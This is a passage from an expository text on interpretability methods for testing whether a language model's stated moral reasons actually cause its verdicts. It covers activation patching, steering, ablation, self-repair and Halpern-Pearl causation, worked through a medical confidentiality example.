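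To test whether some subspace of the activations plays this role, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the algorithm predicts the result. In one version of the case, the patient has expressed no wish either way. The score is (3 + 2) − 3 = 2, so the verdict is "do not tell". In a second version, the doctor learned of the epilepsy by seeing the patient have a seizure in the street, and nobody confided anything. The researcher copies only the candidate subspace from the second run into the first. If that subspace plays the role of the confidentiality variable, the score should fall to −1 and the verdict should change to "tell". For other pairs of cases, the algorithm predicts no change, so the network's verdict should stay the same. She measures success by the fraction of pairs for which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

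The subspace doesn't have to line up with individual units. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activations after which a few of the new coordinates behave like the variable. This suits distributed representations well, but it also gives the search a lot of freedom to find what the researcher hoped for.

### Moral foundations in fourteen models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied the first two methods to moral values. They took their concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. They studied seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow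 instructions.

They began with a published set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play, which violates Care. They had a language model write more in the same style until each moral foundation had over 200, and human experts reviewed them. A sixth category contained breaches of social convention. At every layer, they averaged the activations at the end of each scenario for one foundation, then subtracted the average for a comparison set. In the main tests, that set was the social convention scenarios. They also checked whether length or tone could confound the comparison. Average lengths in all categories were between 12 and 15 words, and the moral scenarios were not uniformly gloomier than the conventional ones.

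To test whether the vectors were meaningful outside the scenarios, they computed v·h for Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, the posts about that foundation scored 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations higher than the comparison posts at the best layer. Further training changed the size of these gaps. For example, it widened the gap for Care in Llama-3.1-8B and narrowed all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

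Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as "highly separable", which is too strong for these numbers. They also report how often a randomly chosen post about a foundation outscores a randomly chosen comparison post, where 50% would be chance. The median over the base models was about 61% for Authority, the most separable foundation, and 56% for Loyalty, the least. These figures come from the layers where the gap was largest on the same posts, which biases them upward. The directions therefore carry some information about the foundations in ordinary prose, but a researcher could not rely on one of them to determine whether a particular post involved loyalty.

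Yu and colleagues used steering to test whether the directions affect what the models do. They added multiples of each vector to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire on moral values, with ratings from 1 to 5. The amount added ranged from −20% to +20% of the typical size of an activation at that layer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so steering had not simply broken the models.

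The effects were mostly small. The largest push moved the rating by about 0.08 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (slope 0.41), 0.28 points in the instruction-trained version (slope 1.42), and half a point in the instruction-trained Mistral-7B (slope 2.62). The straight-line response is unsurprising, because a small push on almost any smooth calculation produces a nearly proportional change. The team also selected the layer with the steepest rise for each foundation. A comparison with random directions, with layers selected the same way, would show how much of the effect depends on the moral content of the vectors.

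For four of the models, the team then used sparse autoencoders to find the ten dictionary directions closest to each foundation's vector, and steered along their sum. This moved the ratings more than the original vector had in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, it lowered the knowledge test score by about 3.4 points, while the original vector had lowered it by at most 0.6. Because the team chose the ten directions for their closeness to the vector, the result is not an independent discovery of the same five foundations. But in the two Llama models, the ten were substantially closer to the vector than the team's baseline for an arbitrary direction, so those dictionaries do seem to contain something related to the foundations.

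All of this evidence comes from adding a value to a model. A negative push differs from ablation because it subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, whether or not the input had put any there. The experiments show that extra Care can raise a model's ratings for Care, but they don't show whether Care influences those ratings without a push.

### Removing one value without another

Yu and colleagues conclude that moral concepts in these models are "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled". How disentangled they are matters to anyone who wants to remove one value and keep the rest.

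They measured how well the vectors separated posts about one foundation from posts about another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between Sanctity and Authority was 0.82 standard deviations, but the gap between Loyalty and Authority was only 0.07. That second gap was small in all 14 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.27. In 12 of the 14, Fairness was also closer to Authority than to Care, although the theory usually groups Fairness with Care. In most models, the five foundations therefore behave more like three: Care, Sanctity, and a cluster of Fairness, Loyalty, and Authority. This fits badly with the paper's claim that models separate morality into "irreducible" dimensions.

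A researcher might hope to remove Sanctity from such a model and leave Authority mostly intact, but she would have little reason to expect that if she removed Loyalty. The gaps measure how well posts separate, not the angles between vectors, so she can't put them into the formula for overlap, though they suggest that overlap could be a problem. The five vectors built against social conventions all contain whatever distinguishes moral matters in general from etiquette, so removing any one of them would remove some of that too.

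The steering slopes don't show whether a vector affects only its own foundation, because each slope measures only the effect on that foundation. Steering along the Care vector would give the same slope for Care whether it raised the Care rating alone or all five ratings equally. A researcher needs a table with a row for each value she removes and a column for each value she measures afterwards, with large effects on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. A side experiment comes a little closer to this. The team steered along the difference between Care and Authority and measured the models' answers to a questionnaire from a separate theory of values. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 combinations of model and value, but answers to a question about political ideology did so in only 4 of 14 models.

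In the epilepsy case, confidentiality and damage to trust in doctors may well overlap, since people often mention them together. If removing confidentiality also removed the concern for trust, the score would fall by 5 instead of 3. The researcher would then attribute part of trust's effect to confidentiality. She might do better to test the two as a group.

If silence is the right answer in all the researcher's examples with a confidence, her vector could be a direction for "do not" that doesn't represent confidences at all. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, guarded against a mistake of this kind by writing moral questions that appealed either to rules or to consequences, with both permissive and prohibitive answers for each kind. In three models, one direction tracked the style of reasoning and another tracked the answer, and each was almost uncorrelated with what the other tracked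 (correlations below 0.04). In cases where the two styles pointed to opposite answers, steering along the reasoning-style direction corrected errors on rule-framed questions without changing the judgments on consequence-framed ones.

A removal experiment needs that kind of selectivity. But on new phrasings the direction did only modestly better than methods that used the words alone, so Shi claims that the model is sensitive to styles of moral reasoning, not that it has internalised an ethics. The direction may partly respond to words like "must" and "forbidden".

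### What the model's units are "about"

Dasdan and colleagues instead surveyed the individual units of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model 54 moral prompts: 17 dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself, 6 role-plays, and 31 versions of the trolley problem that varied either the means of diverting the trolley or the identities of the people on the tracks. For each prompt, the Transluce platform listed the units that were unusually active, each with a short description written by a language model. It also grouped similar units into clusters with titles. The team counted a description or title as ethical if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "duty", "harm" or "rights". They excluded 88 units from the single-unit count because their descriptions used such a word in an irrelevant sense.

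For the standard trolley problem, the largest clusters were about medical and scientific terms (172 units), trains (113), mathematics (110), law (89) and the Bible (82). The largest ethical cluster ranked eighth, with 77 units. Across the study, clusters about situations contained two to three times as many units as ethical ones, and the largest cluster was never ethical. These counts alone don't show that the model's verdicts depend more on trains than on ethics.

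The results are less dramatic in the list of single units. In every group of prompts, about 5% of the listed units had ethical descriptions, but in the trolley problems such units made up about 20% of the ten most active. The most active ethical unit typically ranked third in the trolley problems and ninth elsewhere. Even this difference depends heavily on one unit, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. If that unit doesn't count as ethical, the most active ethical unit in a trolley problem typically ranks sixth or seventh, and the share of ethical units in the top ten falls by half.

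Situational clusters are larger than ethical ones, and situational units usually rank above ethical units at the top of the list, but much of this result depends on the labels. The team's list of ethical words does not include "confidentiality", "privacy" or "consent". By their rules, a cluster titled "medical confidentiality" would count as situational, because "medical" is on the list of situational words. Dasdan and colleagues accept the general point. A sound judgment about a medical dilemma presumably needs medical concepts, and a network could reach it through units whose descriptions contain no ethical vocabulary.

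The study has other limits. It covers one small model, with one response per prompt, and has no comparison with prompts unrelated to morality. The recorded activity comes from both the prompt and the model's response, so a unit for ethical dilemmas may have been responding to the model's own moralising. Most importantly, the team observed activity but didn't intervene on it. A unit described as responding to levers was among the top five non-ethical units in 7 of the 16 trolley problems that varied people's identities, but all 16 prompts contain the word "lever". The study doesn't show whether situational or ethical features drive moral verdicts, and the team present it as exploratory, leaving the question of causes to later experiments.

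### Whose concept is it?

Labels can be unreliable for dictionary directions as well as for word lists. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated each direction most strongly and assign a moral foundation where the evidence was strong. Five human annotators then checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them. Even so, in the published list a direction for polite, expert-style answers appears under Authority, with an example about dealing with clutter, and one for the strength and quality of scientific studies appears under Fairness. The paper also cites direction 90260 of layer 19 as an example of emotional distress, which would belong under Care, but its table labels the same direction organisational management, under Authority.

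Mistakes like these are fixable, but the problem has a deeper version. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, divided morality by ethical theory. A language model scored each step of another model's reasoning by distributing 100 points among five theories, including Kant's ethics of duty and Bentham's utilitarianism. Linear probes predicted these points from the activations, with an error 17% to 22% lower than a baseline that used only the typical points for each step. The probes did best at layer 63 of 81 in one model and layer 17 of 81 in another.

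One team looked for five psychological foundations, another for five philosophical theories, and Shi for a contrast between rules and consequences. All three found something in the activations that matched their schemes. The schemes cut across one another, so they can't all be the divisions a model uses in its calculation. Activations contain enough information for researchers to recover many distinctions, including ones that a model never uses.

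A researcher can reply that a label is a hypothesis that can be tested. If a direction stands for confidentiality, it should activate on a secret told to a priest in a text that never uses the word "confidential", and it should not activate on a novel about a confidential agent. The label should also predict the effects of intervening on the direction better than rival labels such as "medical vocabulary" or "reasons for caution". A label that passes these tests may still be the researcher's way of speaking, but what it describes can still be a cause, just as the event we call a "hurricane" in Davidson's example can cause a catastrophe.

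Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries from the model's activations, which was meant to reduce this dependence on the researcher, but the results also depend on the researcher's choices about dictionary size and training, and on chance. A small dictionary might have one direction for secrets, while a larger one has separate directions for medical, legal and family secrets. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries of about 131,000 directions, trained on the same data from a Llama model but with different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their directions.

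There may therefore be no unique "confidentiality feature", but researchers can still locate where the model represents confidentiality, because two dictionaries can split the concept into different features and still place it in the same region. To test this, a researcher can ablate all the directions that respond to medical confidences as a group, then repeat the experiment with a second dictionary that splits the concept differently. If the verdicts change in the same cases, the result doesn't depend on how either dictionary split the concept. Otherwise, the result reflects the choice of dictionary rather than the model.

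### Effects through a dormant route

Even an intervention that does exactly what the researcher predicted can mislead her. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), and a toy network like theirs makes the point. It has three units:

- Unit 1 is 1 when there is a confidence and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it.
- Unit 2 is 0 in every case, though the score would respond to it if it ever changed.
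- Unit 3 is 1 when there is a confidence and 0 otherwise, and it feeds the score.

score for silence = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

The activations are (1, 0, 1) and the score is 1 when the case includes a confidence. The activations are (0, 0, 0) and the score is 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the researcher's candidate direction for confidentiality combines units 1 and 2 equally. She patches the activation along that direction from the case without a confidence into the case with one. The activations become (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the score is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.

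This is what removing confidentiality should do, so she concludes that she has found it. But unit 3, which produced all of confidentiality's effect on the score, hasn't changed. Her direction got its information about the case from a unit that the rest of the model doesn't use, and it affected the score through a unit that normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found examples in both toy models and a real language model.

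Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. In a distributed representation, one can split almost any useful direction into a part that later layers read and a part that they don't, including directions that everyone would accept as good explanations. This objection to the definition seems right, but anyone who named the toy case's direction as the source of the verdict would still be wrong about how the network reached it.

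The researcher can test the supposed effect by discarding the part of her direction that later layers don't read and patching only what is left. In the toy example, that leaves unit 2, which is 0 in both cases, so the patch does nothing and the effect disappears. If her direction had been unit 3, the effect would have survived. She can also check whether the patch produced values that the network never produces by itself, as it did when it set unit 2 to −0.5.

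### Finding any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction has a similar problem. Its tests depend on an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In distributed alignment search the map is a rotation, but more flexible maps are possible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. The paper also demonstrates this with language models whose parameters were still random. These models couldn't work out who receives something in a sentence about two people, but with sufficiently flexible maps, the interchange interventions for that task succeeded every time.

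A complicated map can do the calculation itself, even when the model doesn't. Suppose a model refuses whenever a question contains "doctor" and "employer". If any map is allowed, a researcher could find one under which the model appears to weigh confidentiality at 3 and the patient's refusal at 2. She could equally well find one under which it appears to weigh the employer's dislike of paperwork.

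This also creates a problem for a definition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. But a reason such as "the patient spoke in confidence" is a sentence, so we need a map to compare it with activations. If we could choose any map, every explanation would match.

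The remedy is to restrict the map before looking at the results. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. The usual assumption is that they encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces. A researcher who makes it should say so, because some concepts may not fit. She can then test whether her restriction is tight enough. The same search should fail on a network with random parameters, and when she swaps in an algorithm she knows to be wrong, such as one based on paperwork instead of confidentiality. If the search finds paperwork as readily as confidentiality, finding confidentiality is not good evidence that the model uses it. The search should also succeed on cases that weren't used to choose the map.

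### What a located reason has to show

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property by being present when the property is not.

For confidentiality, the first condition requires new cases. Some should describe a confidence without using the usual words, and some should use those words when nothing has been told in confidence. In some, as in the rewritten epilepsy case, the confidence should favour telling. The researcher should also show that removing the pattern leaves the readings for the patient's refusal, damage to trust and risk to colleagues roughly unchanged. If she can't, she should say that she has found a group of considerations and draw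 her conclusions about the group.

The pattern is comparable to Othello's belief because it can misrepresent the situation. Suppose the prompt is worded so that a remark made at a public meeting looks like a private disclosure, and the pattern is present. If the model then describes the remark as private, the pattern stands for what the model takes to be true. If the model correctly describes the remark as public, the pattern may only be responding to the wording.

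To establish that the model uses a pattern to represent confidentiality, the researcher should test it on a question other than the verdict. She can ask the model whether the patient spoke in confidence, or who else knows about the epilepsy, and check that removing the pattern changes those answers. She can then test whether the same pattern affected the verdict "do not tell". If a pattern had to affect the verdict to count as representing confidentiality, she could never discover that the model represented confidentiality without this making a difference to its verdict, which is the situation in which the stated reason would be unfaithful.

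## Necessity: would the verdict change without the reason?

A researcher who has located a model's representation of confidentiality can ablate it and rerun the epilepsy prompt. If the answer changes from "do not tell" to "tell", the representation was necessary for the verdict. Lawyers call this the but-for test and use it to ask whether a death would have occurred but for the defendant's act.

### The epilepsy case under removal

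In the invented example, removing a consideration sets its weight to 0, and the verdict is "do not tell" only if the score stays above 0. The table shows the score after each removal, first with the original risk to colleagues (weight 3) and then with a slightly greater risk (weight 4).

| Removed | Score if risk weighs 3 | Score if risk weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Confidentiality | 1 | 0 |
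| The patient's refusal | 2 | 1 |
| Damage to trust in doctors | 2 | 1 |

With the original weights, the verdict stays "do not tell" when the researcher removes any one consideration, so no single consideration is necessary. If she stopped there, she would have to conclude that the verdict depended on no particular reason, although only these three considerations keep the score above 0.

When the risk weighs 4, removing confidentiality brings the score down to 0 and the verdict changes. Confidentiality is now necessary, and the other two considerations still are not. But nothing about confidentiality has changed, since it pushes towards silence with a weight of 3 in both columns. Where considerations simply add up, one that supports silence is necessary if and only if

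weight ≥ score

The result therefore depends on both the reason and how close the decision was. If the risk weighed 5, the score would be 2 and all three considerations would be necessary.

This complicates a test of faithfulness, because in the easiest moral questions many considerations tend to point the same way, and the verdict would usually stay the same if any one of them were removed. A model could accurately report its reason for saying that a doctor may not sell a patient's records to a newspaper and still fail the test, while its reasons in borderline cases passed. The researcher can also report the fall in the score, which is 3 in both columns for confidentiality. That measures how much the reason affected the score, but it doesn't show whether the verdict depended on it.

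### What to put in the reason's place

Suppose the reading for confidentiality is 10 in the epilepsy case and 2 in a matching case where nobody confided anything. The researcher could ablate confidentiality by replacing the 10 with zero, the average reading over many texts, the 2 from the matching case, or the reading from a randomly chosen text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between the two readings, and let Δ be the reading without a confidence minus the reading with one. A replacement value v then has the dose

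λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is 6 and Δ is −8. The original reading of 10 has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the reading of 2 from the matching case has a dose of −1. A dose of 0 gives the later layers no information about whether there was a confidence, while a dose of −1 indicates that there wasn't one. Replacing the reading with zero gives a dose of −1.5, which is lower than the dose in an ordinary case without a confidence.

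To see the effect on the verdict, suppose a confidentiality reading of 2 adds 0 to the score, a reading of 10 adds 3, and the contribution rises linearly in between.

| Replacement | Dose | Contribution | Score if risk weighs 3.5 | Score if risk weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Matching case | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Zero | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

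If the risk weighs 4, substituting the value from the matching case changes the verdict, but substituting the midpoint does not. If the risk weighs 3.5, only substituting zero changes it. The same reason in the same model can therefore pass or fail the necessity test, depending on the replacement value.

A human doctor shows why the midpoint and the matching case differ. She may keep quiet to be safe if she can't remember whether the patient spoke in confidence, but she has no such motive if she knows that nobody confided anything. "Without the reason" most naturally means that confidentiality is not at stake, so the matching case is usually the right replacement for a necessity test. The midpoint instead helps test whether the model needs information about confidences to reach its verdict.

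The average reading depends on the texts it is taken over. It will be near 6 over a balanced set of cases with and without a confidence, but near 2 over ordinary text, where medical confidences are rare. Ahmad and colleagues point out that even the balanced average is neutral only across the set as a whole. If the readings for a particular pair of cases are close together, substituting that average can be a very large change for that pair. A reading from a randomly chosen text is even less predictable, because that text may itself involve a confidence, and then the replacement removes nothing.

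Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally regard setting a unit to zero as unprincipled, unless zero is the unit's default value, as it is for the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Replacing activations with their averages can be unnatural too. If the activations of two units always lie on a circle, their average is the circle's centre, a combination the network never produces.

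The researcher also has to decide how much else should change when she removes a reason. If the patient had confided nothing, telling the employer might not damage trust in doctors. Editing the prompt so that nobody confides anything could then remove both considerations, a total weight of 5, and change the verdict. If she instead intervenes at a late layer, after the network has computed the damage to trust, she removes only confidentiality's weight of 3 and the verdict stands. The edited prompt tests whether the verdict depends on the patient having confided something, while the late intervention tests whether it depends on the weight given to confidentiality itself. A stated reason could mean either, so researchers should say which one they tested.

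### Removal tests on moral verdicts

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran removal tests on 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and compared the scores for continuations like "justified" and "wrong". In each model they picked out ten attention heads whose output could shift the moral answer. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information from earlier words to later ones.

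The main test set had 227 pairs of phrases that differed in a moral respect, in some other standard such as prudence or etiquette, or in a merely descriptive quality. Removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions, it reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads caused reductions of only 1% to 3%.

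The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the models rely on the ten heads the researchers identified. But the models rely on those heads just as much when judging a rude remark or a risky shortcut, and Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general circuit for evaluation. A verdict can depend on a part of the network that doesn't represent any consideration, just as a doctor must be awake to decide whether to break a confidence, though being awake isn't one of her reasons. A removal test is therefore weak evidence about reasons until the researcher has shown what the removed part represents.

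In eight of the models, the team also removed or exchanged a direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this lowered the preference for the better phrase by 2% to 11% in moral pairs, and by less or not at all in the other pairs. This effect is more specific but much weaker. It also concerns morality in general, which is broader than a single consideration like confidentiality.

*Tracing Moral Foundations* had added values to models without removing any. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) includes a removal test for similar directions in OLMo-2 7B, an openly available model. Removing the direction for one moral foundation worsened the model's continuations more for that foundation than for the others. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the test used only 48 prompts and did not compare the result with the effect of removing random directions, and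 the paper calls it preliminary.

### Causes that hide one another

Mueller argues that removal tests systematically miss some causes. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so neither counts as a cause when a but-for test is applied to each in turn. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination.

Something similar can happen in a network when a unit's response levels off. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the input of a unit whose output follows the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The output is 0.9997 with both heads, 0.982 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing either head lowers the output by less than 0.02, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would probably dismiss both as unimportant. Mueller notes that engineers can often remove many of a network's parameters, or train a smaller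 network to imitate it, without much loss of performance, which suggests that redundancy is common.

Redundancy can affect a test of a moral reason in two ways. If two attention heads both carry confidentiality, removing one leaves confidentiality in place, so the researcher can't learn from the test whether the verdict needed it. If one head carries confidentiality and the other carries the patient's refusal, removing the first does remove the reason, and the verdict doesn't need it. The model gives the same verdict in both cases. To distinguish them, the researcher can check whether the model, after the removal, still answers correctly when asked whether the patient spoke in confidence.

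Mueller qualifies the argument by noting that nobody had yet shown that simultaneous overdetermination occurs in large language models, only that it was possible. When several parts of a network push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect on the score. In the epilepsy example, confidentiality's contribution shows up in the score but not in the verdict. The problem returns when researchers discard effects below a set minimum, as they often do. If networks represent some kinds of consideration more redundantly than others, those kinds will be missed most often. Training might reinforce a model's most important values in many places, in which case removal tests would be worst at finding those values, but this is only a guess.

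### Backup heads and self-repair

A related problem is that when researchers removed some parts of a model, others seemed to take over. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup heads, began to do the same job. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers could compensate for one another in a larger model, and named this the Hydra effect. Researchers now call the general phenomenon self-repair. Mueller classes both cases as preemption, where one cause keeps another from acting, rather than as true overdetermination.

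Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in 2024. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives their formula as

change in score ≈ −direct effect + self-repair

The direct effect is what a head's own output adds to the final score. If a head adds 3 but removing it lowers the score by only 1, self-repair made up the other 2. The 2025 paper followed one of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small while training the model further on the same task. Self-repair for that head grew steadily until it changed abruptly. This result covers only one head, but it suggests that developers may need to repeat a removal test whenever they retrain a model.

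Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to a step that rescales activations to a standard size, so that removing one contribution enlarges the rest. They traced another part to a few units in late layers. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They gave four models, each from a different family, pairs of statements that were identical except for one detail that made one true and the other false, and asked for a verdict of "true" or "false". In each model they found one or two units, the core, that carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core to various doses and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. Within the natural range, from −1 to 1, they found that a direction's contribution followed a straight line:

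contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that the direction counteracted the core whenever the core was active. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights. The lines also predicted the contributions at two doses the team had left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

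If a head adds 3 to the score and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. On this account, the network repaired nothing, because the counterweight was already subtracting before the head was removed. A researcher who had measured the head's contribution in isolation would mistake the smaller drop for repair. The straight lines support this account, because if a backup part switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

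These results come from one factual task, with the answer read from a single word. The team chose the directions because they promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity, which may partly explain why the large majority were counterweights. But in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the sentences about names also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a partly matching result in another model, Pythia-410M. The study removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another. With each removal, the heads that normally suppress a word the model is about to repeat grew weaker, and by the tenth their suppression had almost gone. That looks like the release of a counterweight. But the backup heads also contributed more, which did not happen when the study cut only the direct connections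 from the removed heads to selected backup heads. So the backup heads must have been responding to more than the loss of that direct input, perhaps to changes that reached them through other parts of the model.

Self-repair leads a researcher to underestimate how strongly confidentiality by itself pushed a moral verdict towards silence. But if she wants to know whether the verdict would have been different without confidentiality, the later parts' responses are part of the answer. This holds at least when she uses a replacement that the network would produce in a real case without a confidence, because the counterweights would respond to that case in much the same way.

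### The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause

The but-for test finds no cause in the original epilepsy case, although the three considerations against telling plainly produced the verdict between them. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The definition applies to a set of variables linked by equations that determine each variable's value from the others. A set of variables X, with the values it actually has, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

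- Both happened. The variables in X have those values, and the outcome occurs.
- A change in X would have made a difference. There are other values for X that prevent the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at the values they actually have.
- X contains nothing superfluous. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that we may also hold other variables at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why this helps. A bank checks the credit of men who apply for loans and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. It would also have rejected her if her credit had been good, because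 she is a woman. So on the but-for test, neither her sex nor her credit caused the rejection. But Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and imagine her as a man, she gets the loan, so her sex was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes her credit a cause.

A researcher can use this permission to hold the backup heads at the values they had in the original run while she removes the head that carries confidentiality. If the verdict then changes, the removed head was a cause of it, even though the verdict would have survived an ordinary ablation.

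In the epilepsy case the considerations don't affect one another, so holding some of them fixed makes no difference. Changing more than one at a time does:

- Without confidentiality and the patient's refusal, the score is 4 − 5 = −1.
- Without confidentiality and damage to trust, the score is 4 − 5 = −1.
- Without the patient's refusal and damage to trust, the score is 4 − 4 = 0.

Removing any of these pairs changes the verdict to "tell". Removing a single consideration does not, so each pair is minimal and counts as a cause. Confidentiality is only part of a cause. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, which allow other variables to take values they didn't actually have, each of the three considerations would count as a cause by itself.

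Halpern's definition is clearly better than the but-for test for testing stated reasons. Suppose the model had given the employer's dislike of paperwork as its reason, but this had no weight. The but-for test gives the same result for paperwork and confidentiality, since removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged. On Halpern's definition, confidentiality is part of a cause and paperwork isn't, because any set that includes paperwork would have the same effect on the verdict without it. The risk to colleagues isn't part of a cause of silence either, since removing it only raises the score.

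### Where the definition is contestable

The definition can still leave out a consideration that pushed towards the verdict. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison while Jane gives him half a dose. If Julie could have given him nothing, her act alone is the cause of his death. Jane's act is not part of any cause, since any set with both acts has a superfluous member. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, changing her act alone would not have saved Bob, and the two acts together are the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal role should depend on what Julie might have done instead.

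The same thing can happen to a moral consideration. Suppose confidentiality adds 3 to the score, the patient's refusal adds 2, and the risk subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Removing confidentiality lowers the score to 0 and changes the verdict, while removing the refusal only lowers it to 1. Confidentiality is therefore a cause by itself, and the refusal isn't part of any cause, although it counted towards silence. But if the researcher replaces confidentiality with its midpoint value, it still adds 1.5. Neither this replacement nor removing the refusal is then enough alone to change the verdict, but together they bring the score to −0.5, so the refusal becomes part of a cause. Under Halpern's definition, the choice of replacement for one consideration can therefore still affect whether another counts as part of a cause, even if the researcher never meant to test the other.

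Halpern discusses a similar case in which two companies pollute a river and one released enough to kill the fish on its own. He says the right answer isn't clear, and suggests that a measure of degree of responsibility or blame might handle the case better. That seems reasonable in law, where courts must often divide blame, but it leaves open whether the smaller contributor was a cause.

Something can also count too easily as part of a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim would have died if the assassin had added the poison and the bodyguard had left out the antidote, so the bodyguard's act counts as part of a cause of the victim's survival. A model might contain a safeguard that would have kept it silent in other circumstances but did nothing in this case. Halpern suggests excluding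 comparisons with situations that are less normal than the actual one. For a moral verdict, somebody would have to decide which situations count as normal.

### Computing causes for a network

Finding every cause requires testing combinations of settings for the variables. Each variable can be changed, held fixed or left to follow its equation, so n variables allow about 3ⁿ combinations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) reduces the work by testing many combinations at once. Its program calculates the highest and lowest outputs that a group of combinations could produce. The program discards the group if the entire range leaves the prediction unchanged, and it has found a cause if the entire range changes the prediction. Otherwise, it splits the group and tests each part.

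With a limit of 180 seconds per test, the program found all the causes in every test with up to 28 variables. At 28 variables there are about 23 trillion combinations, and the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the tests with 30 variables ran out of time, as did all those with 34. Trying combinations one by one already failed at 22 variables. Of the 115 tests that the program completed, 69% had more than one cause, so a method that returned a single cause would usually have missed at least one.

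The variables in these tests were yes-or-no facts about the input, and the networks were tiny compared with a language model. The program also needs a diagram of how the input facts affect one another. Strobel and colleagues did a case study of a network that flags American households receiving food assistance for a check on errors in their benefits. When they treated the facts about each household as independent, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and about 15% of the causes were spurious according to their diagram. Treating confidentiality and damage to trust as independent could produce similar errors.

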